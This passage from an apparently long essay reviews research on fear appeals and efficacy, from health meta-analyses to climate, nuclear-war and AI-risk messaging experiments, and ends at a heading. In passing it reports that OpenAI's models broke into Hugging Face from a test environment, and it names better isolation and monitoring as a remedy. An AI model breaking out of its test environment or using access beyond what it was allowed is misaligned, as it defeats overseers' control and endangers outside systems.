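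Lucy Popova's 2012 review raised wider doubts. According to the encyclopedia article *Extended parallel process model*, researchers still disagreed about how to measure the model's main ideas after twenty years of use, and not all of its hypotheses had found support. Some predictions have held up, though. In *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021) surveyed 164 college students twice about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the results matched all the model's predictions about danger control. But the surveys measured beliefs the students already held, and students who believed in distancing may have differed from the others in many ways. To measure a message's effect, researchers need to randomly assign who receives it.

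### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 papers, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In every experiment, one group saw a frightening message and another saw a less frightening one, a neutral one or none. For each experiment, the researchers averaged the results on attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single effect size.

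On average, the messages moved people modestly in the direction they recommended, which is clearly not a backfire. The average effect was *d* = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message scored above the other group's average.

Tannenbaum and colleagues then tested two versions of the claim that fear needs a remedy. The strong version holds that a frightening message with no statement about efficacy does harm, and the weak version that it merely works less well. The average effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples whose messages included such a statement and 0.21 in the 154 whose messages did not. The confidence interval for the second group was 0.13 to 0.29, all above zero. They therefore rejected the strong version and accepted the weak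 one.

They also tested Janis's curve, using the 21 samples from experiments that compared at least three levels of fear. Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05), but the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the data don't rule out a real difference in either direction. Their best guess was that extra fear stops helping beyond a certain point.

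Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a much gloomier conclusion two years earlier. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. To see why they wanted both threat and efficacy varied, suppose researchers give smokers either a mild or a frightening leaflet, and give half of each group a helpline number. Among smokers who get both the frightening leaflet and the number, 20% try to quit, compared with 10% in each of the other three groups. Researchers who gave every smoker the number would conclude that fear doubled attempts to quit, while researchers who gave nobody the number would conclude that fear had no effect.

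Only six studies met these criteria. Frightening people changed their behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). When efficacy was low, the estimated effect of threat was negative but fell just short of statistical significance. Peters and colleagues advised campaigners to use threatening messages only after a pilot study had shown that their campaign raised efficacy.

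Neither group of researchers separated the two kinds of efficacy, but Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) did. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* covered 84 papers with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, and counted only effects on intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.35 when they explained that the recommended action worked, and 0.18 when they left this out. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no measurable difference (0.29 with this reassurance, 0.31 without it).

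This would mean that telling Carol "a law requiring outside inspections would catch problems like this one" is more useful than telling her "writing to your senator is easy." But most people already know how to use a condom or put on sunscreen, so telling them they can may add little, whereas few people know how to influence a technology company. The evidence is also limited. Two-thirds of the comparisons contained no self-efficacy information, and when Bigsby and Albarracín looked for experiments that varied the two kinds of information independently, they found only one, a 1987 study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux. Its results are hard to reconcile with any of the theories. By Tannenbaum and colleagues' calculations, the frightening message had its largest effect (an effect size of 1.42) on the women who received no efficacy information of either kind.

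Sheeran and colleagues got a different result in a 2014 meta-analysis that Bigsby and Albarracín summarise. They compared interventions by how much they changed people's beliefs, not by what the messages contained. Interventions that raised only response efficacy had an advantage of 0.38 over those that did not, while those that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an advantage of 0.98 over those that raised neither. So self-efficacy may matter a great deal, even if a sentence of encouragement seldom produces it. Each figure is based on only seven or eight studies, not all of which used fear appeals.

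### Why the meta-analyses disagree

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcomes | Effect of fear (*d*) with efficacy | Effect of fear (*d*) without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | 0.31 | Negative, but could be chance |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín, response efficacy | 158 comparisons | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 |
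| Bigsby and Albarracín, self-efficacy | The same comparisons | Intentions and behaviour | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for including studies. In an account for Sciencer (2016), Peters argued that earlier reviewers had not been strict enough, because only experiments that also raised people's confidence could show whether fear can work. His rule makes for a fairer test of the theory but leaves only six studies, so one unusual result can move the average a long way. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but they mostly compared experiments whose messages included efficacy statements with experiments whose messages did not. Those experiments also differed in topic, audience and remedy, any of which could account for part of the gap between 0.43 and 0.21.

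The remedy appears to matter more when researchers compare frightening messages within the same experiment. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 such comparisons, in which people who received efficacy information scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than people who received a similar warning with either no efficacy information or discouraging information. This is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues reported, but both teams drew on the same small literature, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

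The phrase "low efficacy" also covers both messages that don't mention whether the remedy works and messages that discourage the reader. In a study of people with bulimia, Smalec and Klingle told one group that asking for help would be easy and another that it would "probably be pretty difficult". Fear had an effect of 1.40 in the encouraged group and −0.60 in the discouraged group, though each figure comes from only 22 people. Tannenbaum and colleagues put the discouraging message in the same category as messages that didn't mention efficacy.

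Saying nothing about a remedy probably does less damage than discouraging people about it, because they rely on what they already believe. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows that quitting would reduce the risk, even if the packet doesn't say so. In an experiment on tetanus by Ordoñana and colleagues, fear worked about as well without an efficacy message (0.59) as with one (0.52), perhaps because students had heard of vaccines before. In a study of smokers by Wong and Cappella, however, the effect was −0.01 with little efficacy information and 0.81 with a lot of it. Smokers know that quitting reduces the risk, but many have tried to quit and failed.

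#### Intentions and behaviour

Studies that measure intentions tend to show larger effects than studies that measure behavior, because intending to act is easier than acting. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without.

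Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions, but they could not establish an effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour. Fear appeals worked about twice as well for actions people take once, such as getting an injection (effect size 0.43), as for actions they have to repeat, such as exercising (0.21). This suggests that fear would be better at prompting a single letter to a senator than years of political campaigning.

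#### The fear in the message and the fear in the reader

Witte's model is about what people feel and believe, but most experiments vary only what they read or watch. Of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, 71 included a measure of how afraid people were. In those, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation on average. In the rest, it is unknown whether the messages frightened anyone. If they didn't, the results are not evidence against a theory about frightened people.

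People who are afraid may still not change what they do. In *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013) found a strong correlation (0.64) between seeing a threatening road-safety message and reporting fear. Yet in Tannenbaum and colleagues' 27 samples on driving safety, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

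Janis's curve may also hold in a modified form. Bigsby and Albarracín cite two studies, from 2016 and 2017, that tracked how each person's fear related to persuasion instead of comparing a frightened group with a calm one. Both found the curve, which had not appeared in comparisons between groups. Too few studies have used this design to combine their results, and it is not yet clear how much a remedy changes the curve's shape.

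### The dispute of 2018

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. In 2018 Gerjo Kok, Peters and three colleagues criticised what they called "the false belief in fear appeals". As *Change of risk behaviour in young people* recounts, they argued that threat produces the desired behaviour only in people with high self-efficacy. They were unconvinced by studies in which frightening pictures on cigarette packets appeared to work, because the researchers had not considered how confident smokers were that they could quit.

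Seven commentaries followed, several of them hostile. Critics accused Kok and colleagues of reading the literature one-sidedly. Benjamin White and Dolores Albarracín, who had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis with Tannenbaum, replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Noel Brewer and two colleagues defended the pictorial warnings on cigarette packs. Brewer's team had published a trial in 2016 in which 2,149 American smokers carried packs with either pictorial or text-only warnings for four weeks. Of the smokers with pictorial warnings, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text-only warnings.

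The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. A health minister deciding whether to put pictures on cigarette packets needs to know whether more people will try to quit, and the trial measured that directly. Kok and colleagues wanted to know whether the pictures would also have worked on smokers who thought quitting was impossible, which the trial cannot show. Both sides could be right if most smokers have some confidence that they can quit.

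In their reply to the commentaries, Kok and colleagues said they thought everyone now accepted that frightening messages have small effects at best on people who doubt that they can act, unless something also raises their confidence. The remaining disagreement was over whether the effect is small or negative. This was one side's description of the consensus, but it fits what Tannenbaum's group had concluded about the weak and strong hypotheses.

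### Weaker, useless or harmful

There is good evidence that a warning is *weaker* without a credible remedy. All three meta-analyses support this, despite their different rules, and Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that the most useful addition is a reason to think the action would work.

A frightening warning may not change behaviour among people who think they can do nothing. Peters and colleagues found no benefit in that situation, though the six studies they analysed are too few to establish that the true effect is zero. The wider literature doesn't refute their finding, because many of the people studied already knew of a remedy.

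Researchers have not shown that leaving out the remedy does harm on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues' results are strong evidence that it doesn't in ordinary health messages. But some people could be harmed even if the average effect is positive. Suppose a warning raises willingness to act by 10 points among 70 readers and lowers it by 10 points among 30 others. The average rises by 4 points, and if the standard deviation is 20, *d* is 0.2, almost exactly what Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without efficacy statements. A meta-analysis of group averages would give the same result if every reader's willingness rose by 4 points.

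These experiments also define "harm" narrowly, as movement away from the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour. A warning that made someone slightly more willing to act but much more inclined to avoid the news would count as a success on the usual measures. If a warning left people more fatalistic without changing their intentions, most of these experiments would not have detected the change.

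Applying the findings to AI is riskier still, because readers have so little prior knowledge to draw on. The typical health message names a danger that people can reduce themselves with a remedy they have heard of. Messages about the environment and society fit this description least and had the smallest average effect of Bigsby and Albarracín's topics, just 0.06, perhaps because no individual can remove those dangers alone.

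Some AI warnings go beyond omitting a remedy and give readers reason to doubt that anyone has one. Hubinger, for example, wrote that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence, though his statement leaves open whether a ban would work. Health researchers seldom test messages that lower people's confidence in a remedy, partly because they consider it unethical to discourage people from protecting themselves. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 17 comparisons in which a frightening message cast doubt on the remedy. The average effect was still positive, at 0.23, but they thought there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion. In those experiments, a working remedy usually existed, and the researchers could tell people about it afterwards.

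## Efficacy against a danger no individual can remove

A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet can quit, but a newspaper reader who learns that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face can only help persuade people who could make the models safer, such as company managers, legislators or the researchers who build them. Warnings about climate change and nuclear war, which researchers have studied for decades, are closer comparisons because nobody can remove either danger alone.

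### Collective and political efficacy

*Collective efficacy* is the belief that a group acting together can reduce a danger. *Political efficacy* has an internal and an external part, and *Good News in Bad News* (2017) quotes the usual definitions of both, which date from 1991. *Internal* efficacy is belief in one's own "competence to understand and to participate effectively in politics". *External* efficacy is belief about "the responsiveness of governmental authorities and institutions to citizen demands".

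A person can have a lot of one kind of efficacy and little of the others. Suppose Nina, who wrote to her senator about AI, used to work for a state legislator. She can read a bill and knows whom to call about it and when, so her internal efficacy is high. But her old job also convinced her that politicians listen mainly to donors, so her external efficacy is low. Her collective efficacy is low too, because she expects that even a huge campaign would only drive AI companies abroad. Telling Nina how easy it is to write to a senator wouldn't help, because she already knows.

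Collective efficacy doesn't always depend on government. Coxon's resignation posts appealed mainly to other AI researchers. If enough of them refused to work on self-improving systems, they could slow a company down without Congress, so someone with no faith in politicians might still have faith in researchers.

*Internal, External, and Government Political Efficacy* uses the term *government efficacy* for the belief that democratic institutions are competent. This differs from external efficacy, the belief that government responds to the public. A person might expect Congress to create an AI inspectorate in response to public pressure and still doubt that the inspectors would know what to look for.

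Whether campaigning seems worthwhile depends on several of these beliefs at once. Imagine a reader who puts the chance of a large campaign forming at 50%, the chance that Congress would then pass an inspection law at 20%, and the chance that the law would prevent a disaster at 40%:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04

She gives the whole plan a 4% chance of success. An article that persuaded her Congress was twice as responsive would raise her estimate to 8%. If she thought inspections could never work, her estimate would be zero whatever she believed about Congress. People don't usually do this arithmetic, but it illustrates why a message can correct one belief and still leave someone with no reason to act.

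### Frightening messages about climate change

Many climate campaigners believe that messages of doom put people off. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), a common source for this belief, reports two studies of how people respond to pictures and other representations of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but generally didn't make people feel personally engaged. Images connected to everyday concerns did better. But personal engagement is different from political support. A voter who sees a picture of a stranded polar bear might feel remote from the problem and still favour a carbon tax.

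O'Neill, Boykoff and colleagues later measured importance and efficacy separately in *On the Use of Imagery for Climate Change Engagement*. At workshops in Australia, Britain and the United States, people sorted newspaper images twice, once by how important each made climate change feel and once by how able to act it made them feel. Pictures of climate impacts made the issue feel important but left people feeling less able to act. The researchers recorded only these immediate feelings, not what participants did later.

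The best-known evidence of a backfire comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), which argued that many people believe the world is basically just, and that a catastrophe which would hurt innocent people, including children, threatens this belief. Some people protect the belief by deciding the catastrophe isn't real.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In the first, researchers measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world, then had them read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the hopeless version increased scepticism and the version with solutions reduced it.

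The second experiment had only 45 participants, recruited online. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", which were meant to briefly strengthen their belief in a just world. The other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. After dire warnings about the climate, those with the stronger belief in a just world were more sceptical.

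These results concern denial, not fatalism, and the experiments were very small. Ten years later, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer himself, with Abeles and other colleagues, called the original studies underpowered, meaning that they had too few participants to measure the effect reliably. The paper proposed replications with 6,860 people but contained no results, so the evidence for the backfire still comes from the 142 people in the original studies.

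A much larger experiment suggests that extra alarm may make little difference. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared two messages among 10,527 people. One said that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and the other added that scientists agree it is a crisis. The two messages worked equally well, and neither directly increased support for public action. The word "crisis" is mild next to a description of starvation and drowned cities, so this is weak evidence about how people respond to messages of doom.

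### What television news left out

Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman read transcripts of 440 American network news broadcasts about climate change for their article *Threat Without Efficacy?* (2014). The broadcasts aired on ABC, CBS and NBC between 2005 and the middle of 2011. About 60% mentioned the effects of climate change and 59% mentioned something people could do about it, but only 23% mentioned both, according to the University of Michigan's *Network news climate change stories rarely report both impact, action*. If the two topics had been unrelated, about 35% of the broadcasts would have mentioned both.

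Pacific Standard's *The Media Is Only Telling You Half of the Climate Change Story* overstated how often stories about the effects of climate change mentioned no action. It reported that nearly nine in ten did, which reverses the actual finding that 87.3% of the stories that mentioned no action discussed the effects. The published figures imply that the correct share is about 60%, which is still a majority.

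Even stories about action could be discouraging. The networks usually presented a proposed policy as a fight between politicians and interest groups, and seldom explained how it would reduce emissions. Hart thought this would give viewers the impression that government was unlikely to respond. Nexus Media News adds that stories about action tended to mix encouraging and discouraging information, and that they contained little about what individuals could do.

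Hart and Feldman counted topics, so these figures do not measure how viewers reacted. Hart also told Pacific Standard that the separation probably mattered less to people who read several stories, but he thought coverage was so scarce that many would see only one.

### Messages about political action

Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, tested whether information about political action would help. In June 2014 they gave 425 American adults one of four invented news articles. Three described a real plan by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut carbon pollution from power plants by 30%, and each of these stressed a different reason for confidence:

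- The article on internal efficacy explained that it was easy to send the agency a comment on the plan.
- The article on external efficacy explained that the agency took public comments seriously and might change the plan because of them.
- The article on response efficacy explained that the plan would slow the rise in temperatures and that other countries might follow.

All three ended with a paragraph on the damage climate change would do. The fourth article contained only that paragraph.

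The articles about the plan made people more hopeful. On a scale from 1 to 7, average hope was 3.23 after the article about damage alone, 3.81 after the one on internal efficacy, 3.99 after external efficacy and 4.24 after response efficacy. The largest gain, about 0.6 standard deviations, is big for a single news article. But none of the articles directly changed how likely people said they were to contact officials, protest, sign petitions, donate or volunteer.

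Feldman and Hart attribute this result to the articles' effects on hope and fear, which partly cancelled out. People who felt more hope intended to do more, but so did people who felt more fear, which the researchers had not expected. Among political moderates, the article on response efficacy raised intended activism by an estimated 0.29 points through greater hope and lowered it by 0.22 points through reduced fear, for a net gain of 0.07 points on a seven-point scale. If this is right, a message that reassures people can also make them see less need to act.

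The results call for caution because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions. People who already cared about the climate may have been both more afraid and more willing to protest. The article about damage was also roughly a third as long as the others and never mentioned the EPA's plan, so readers of the other three may have become more hopeful just from learning that a plan existed.

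In a later experiment, Hart and Feldman (2016) used discouraging articles as well as encouraging ones. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, the experiment had six versions, a positive and a negative one for each kind of efficacy. Articles that portrayed political participation as easy increased people's belief that they could take part. Articles that portrayed government as unresponsive reduced people's belief that it would listen, while positive articles about government had little effect. A single article may therefore damage trust in government more easily than it can build it.

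### Hope and doubt

Hope is not always a reason to act, because a hopeful person may expect the problem to solve itself. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) measured this *false hope* as well as *constructive hope*, the expectation that people will solve the problem. They also measured constructive and fatalistic doubt. The table pairs the climate statements that Undark reports, slightly shortened, with invented equivalents for AI.

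| Belief | Climate statement | People who agreed were politically | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | More engaged | Governments will agree on inspections in time |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | Less engaged | AI will turn out fine whatever companies do |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | More engaged | Companies won't slow down unless somebody makes them |
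| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't fight Mother Nature | Less engaged | Nobody can influence how AI turns out |

People with false hope and people with fatalistic doubt, the two beliefs that went with less engagement, both think human action makes no difference. Someone with false hope who accepts that the danger is real is therefore a fatalist too. People with constructive hope or constructive doubt think human action can affect the outcome. Marlon and colleagues also found that these last two beliefs interacted, and suggest that people may be most willing to act when they think humanity can solve the problem and see that it isn't yet doing enough.

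This was a survey, so it cannot show that hope or doubt caused anyone to act. Campaigning might just as well make people hopeful. Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?* argues that hope mostly makes people feel better and can lead them to see possibilities that don't exist. An AI company could easily encourage false hope by publishing an alarming test result with a vague assurance that its engineers are working on it.

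### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment to include a doom message. Between July 2022 and July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Behavioural scientists proposed the interventions, and the organisers chose those best supported by earlier research.

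One intervention was deliberately frightening. It told readers that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone worried about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". It also showed pictures of the consequences. Others included examples of successful collective action, such as the international effort to restore the ozone layer, and an exercise in writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult.

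Vlasceanu and colleagues then measured four things:

1. *Belief*: how accurate people thought four statements were, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. *Policy support*: how far they agreed with nine policies, including higher carbon taxes, on the same scale.
3. *Sharing*: whether they were willing to post a fact about the carbon emissions of meat and dairy on social media.
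4. *Effort*: how many pages of a dull task they completed, up to eight. Each page had 60 numbers, and people had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page completed, the researchers paid for one real tree.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group, the most of the eleven messages. The largest gains in belief and policy support were much smaller: 2.3 points for belief, from an exercise that made climate change feel closer to home, and 2.6 points for policy support, from the letter. On the tree-planting task, no message did better than the passage from Dickens, and four did worse, including the doom message.

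The effects also depended on what people already believed. Among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, the doom message reduced support for climate policy, but it still made sceptics more willing to share the post. A campaigner seeking new supporters for a carbon tax would have done better without the message, even though counting shares would have suggested that it worked on everyone.

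Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the doom message may have reduced tree planting by making people feel helpless. They also suggest that people who had already spent several minutes on the survey may have wanted to finish, since the four interventions that reduced planting were the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other interventions, not including the doom message, now appeared to increase planting.

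People might also have felt that sharing the post was contribution enough. In every group, though, people who were willing to share it also tended to plant more trees, which is evidence against this explanation. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because the most committed people would probably do more of both.

The tree task is also an odd test of political fatalism. A person who decides that a few trees are pointless against a global catastrophe may be right, and may want a carbon tax even more as a result. The experiment measured support for such taxes but not whether people campaigned for them. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite earlier research in which presenting climate change as a problem for individuals made people feel helpless and worry that others would not do their share. The same could happen if a newspaper followed a story about dangerous AI with advice to use chatbots less.

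### Experiments on climate campaigning

Several of the same researchers later ran an experiment on political action itself. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents. Most of the interventions took four or five minutes, so the control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots to keep the time similar.

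The most consistently effective intervention combined collective efficacy with pleasant emotions. It described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for the climate measures in the Inflation Reduction Act, and presented taking part as a way to become happier and connect with others. It raised a combined score for public advocacy, which included joining a mailing list and committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points. A similar score for political advocacy, which included signing petitions and writing to representatives, rose by 6 points.

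Follow-up studies suggested that both ingredients mattered, since neither worked as well alone. An intervention that paired a warning about storms, droughts and heat waves with information about solutions was less effective. This doesn't quite fit the usual advice from health research to combine a threat with a remedy. But that intervention also addressed injustice and lacked the same success stories, so the warning may not have been what made it less effective.

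Some of the outcomes were real actions. In the control group, 41% of people wrote a letter to a representative, which the researchers then delivered. The best intervention for letters presented protecting the environment as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take 41% to about 47%. An increase that large would be a very good result for a newspaper article, but it would probably be harder to achieve, because the participants were paid to take a survey that included the letter, while newspaper readers would have to find the address and start the letter on their own.

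The researchers contacted everyone again two weeks later and detected no difference between any group and the control group. Only about a quarter of people replied, too few to rule out a lasting effect, but the follow-up gives no reason to assume that a single reading turns someone into a campaigner.

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, which tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. Goldwert and colleagues found a message that increased donations, but participants in their experiment gave away the researchers' money. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, Voelkel compared messages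 like these to a session of physical therapy, which can help but won't fix the problem permanently.

The two teams' results also differ by political party. Voelkel and colleagues found that their messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. In Goldwert and colleagues' experiment, most of the interventions had little effect on Republicans, although one that described nature as pure and sacred increased their financial support. Critics also worried that messages tested on people who accept climate science might backfire on those who reject it altogether. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair (2025) agreed that researchers should check for this before anyone uses the messages on a wider audience.

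### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is in some ways a better comparison than climate change, because it would be sudden and catastrophic and only a few people control the weapons. In 1986 the psychologists Wolf, Gregory and Stephan applied protection motivation theory to people's intentions to act against nuclear war.

The theory's questions become much harder to answer in this setting. A smoker rating response efficacy judges whether quitting would protect her lungs. Someone rating a petition against nuclear weapons has to judge whether other people will sign it, whether the government will take notice, and whether the policy it asks for would prevent a war. A low rating could reflect doubts about any of these, and each doubt would call for different information.

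In 1987, Susan Fiske reviewed research on how people reacted to the nuclear threat. She found that the typical American expected a nuclear war to be horrific and supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, but seldom worried about the subject and did nothing about it. Anti-nuclear activists thought about it more often and felt more able to influence politics. This fits the idea that a sense of efficacy turns concern into action, though the activists could also have gained that sense from years of activism.

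The closest thing to a national experiment with a frightening message was the broadcast of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on November 20, 1983. About 100 million Americans watched it, nearly half the country. Beforehand, some people feared that it would traumatise viewers, and others that it would turn them against President Reagan's defence policy. Researchers who surveyed the public just before and after found little change in opinions on nuclear policy, and neither widespread despair nor mass protest followed.

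Many viewers had already heard the message. The nuclear freeze movement had campaigned for several years for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982, voters in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on a freeze had supported it. So, unlike most readers of Coxon's posts, a viewer newly alarmed by the film had a specific demand to support and an organisation to join.

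Average opinion may be the wrong measure when a few people control the danger. Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, before its 1983 broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. The diary entry doesn't prove that the film influenced the treaty. But a warning about AI that changed the minds of ten senior people at the leading companies could matter a great deal without noticeably changing a poll.

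### How far the evidence applies to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI warnings is that a message can spread widely without making people do anything difficult. Coxon's posts spread very widely, and the doom message in the 63-country experiment was also the best at getting people to share. But sharing doesn't show whether anyone became more willing to spend an evening at a public meeting. To learn whether AI warnings lead to political pressure, researchers will have to measure letters, donations and votes, along with belief that action can work.

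Messages about collective efficacy should also work for AI risk, but honest ones will be harder to write. Climate campaigners can describe laws their movement helped to pass, and can cite the repair of the ozone layer as a case of governments cooperating against a global danger. Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk have fewer victories to describe. Inventing or exaggerating one might raise people's confidence for a while and then badly damage it.

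Climate change also has known remedies. Everyone arguing over the EPA's plan understood that burning less coal would reduce emissions, even if they disagreed about the cost. Some AI dangers have known remedies too. For example, better isolation and monitoring of test environments would make another break-in like the one at Hugging Face less likely. But there is no agreed method for aligning superintelligence, and a message that promised one would create false hope. A ban on building superintelligence is more like nuclear disarmament, because people could understand the remedy and still doubt that rival countries would comply.

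People have also had decades to form opinions about the climate. In the 63-country experiment, average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100, which left messages little room to raise it. Effects in the 27-country experiment were larger among people who were less familiar with the message. Most people know much less about AI safety tests, so a single article might change their minds more, towards either constructive concern or fatalism. The small effects in climate research are therefore not a safe guide to how much harm or good publicizing an AI test result could do.

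American opinion on climate change follows party lines. In Feldman and Hart's experiment, the articles that made political moderates more hopeful often did not do the same for conservatives. If opinion on AI is less partisan, a similar message about AI could reach more of the public. This advantage could disappear quickly if one party adopted AI safety as its cause, because people in the other party might dismiss the warnings for the same reasons that many conservatives dismiss climate warnings.

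## Experiments on messages about AI risk

There are fewer experiments on messages about AI risk than on messages about climate change, where researchers have tested dozens of messages on tens of thousands of people. Several of the AI experiments come from people who campaign on the subject. Nearly all of them measure how dangerous people think AI is, but very few measure whether people think anyone can reduce the danger, which is the belief that separates constructive concern from fatalism.

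### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The *fear* article covered only the dangers, the *hope* article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the *mixed* article moved from fear to hope.

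The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fear article's readers gave the risk of an existential catastrophe the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating. The fear article would probably have had a larger effect if people had found it more credible.

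All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hope article were more likely to think regulation would work, and they found the article more credible, which helped explain its effect on support. This fits the health experiments in which frightening messages worked better if they explained that the remedy was effective. People who felt more afraid were also more likely to support regulation, so the hope article did not work by calming people down.

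Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a different pattern, with the fear article increasing it the most. People who felt more hopeful were less likely to want a pause. Feldman and Hart found a similar conflict between hope and fear in their climate experiment. A pause may appeal most to people who think nobody has a solution yet, so news of progress towards a solution could make a pause seem less necessary.

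The fear and hope articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information and start conversations about AI risk in the next six months. This is the opposite of disengagement, although the student measured only intentions.

The student wrote all three articles and tested only one for each emotional tone, so a difference other than tone could explain the results. The student also warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asked readers to interpret it cautiously. As in Feldman and Hart's experiment, the evidence for why the articles had their effects is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves, because only the articles were randomly assigned.

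### Policy support and petitions

Supporting a policy in a survey takes almost no effort. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also let participants sign a real petition. In late 2024 they recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI, automation and jobs. The control group read nothing. Everyone else read a statement by an invented politician, who predicted that the technology would create jobs (optimistic), destroy them (pessimistic) or possibly do both (balanced). In every version, the politician promised policies to match the prediction.

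In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The statements changed these figures by a few percentage points:

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No detectable change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise. But the pessimistic statement, the one most like a warning, increased demand for government action and had no clear effect on petitions. The balanced statement reduced signing, with nearly all of the drop on the optimistic petition, so it is weak evidence that such messages discourage people who want AI restricted.

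About 43% of all participants chose a petition to sign, but only around 3% went to the website and signed one. The researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, which gave people other politics to think about.

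*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an experiment on 2,142 Americans, also found that telling people AI would be good for the environment reduced their support for regulation. The Oxford hope article had the opposite effect, probably because it praised efforts to control AI rather than AI itself. The contrast resembles the one between constructive hope and false hope about the climate.

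### Extinction and present-day harms

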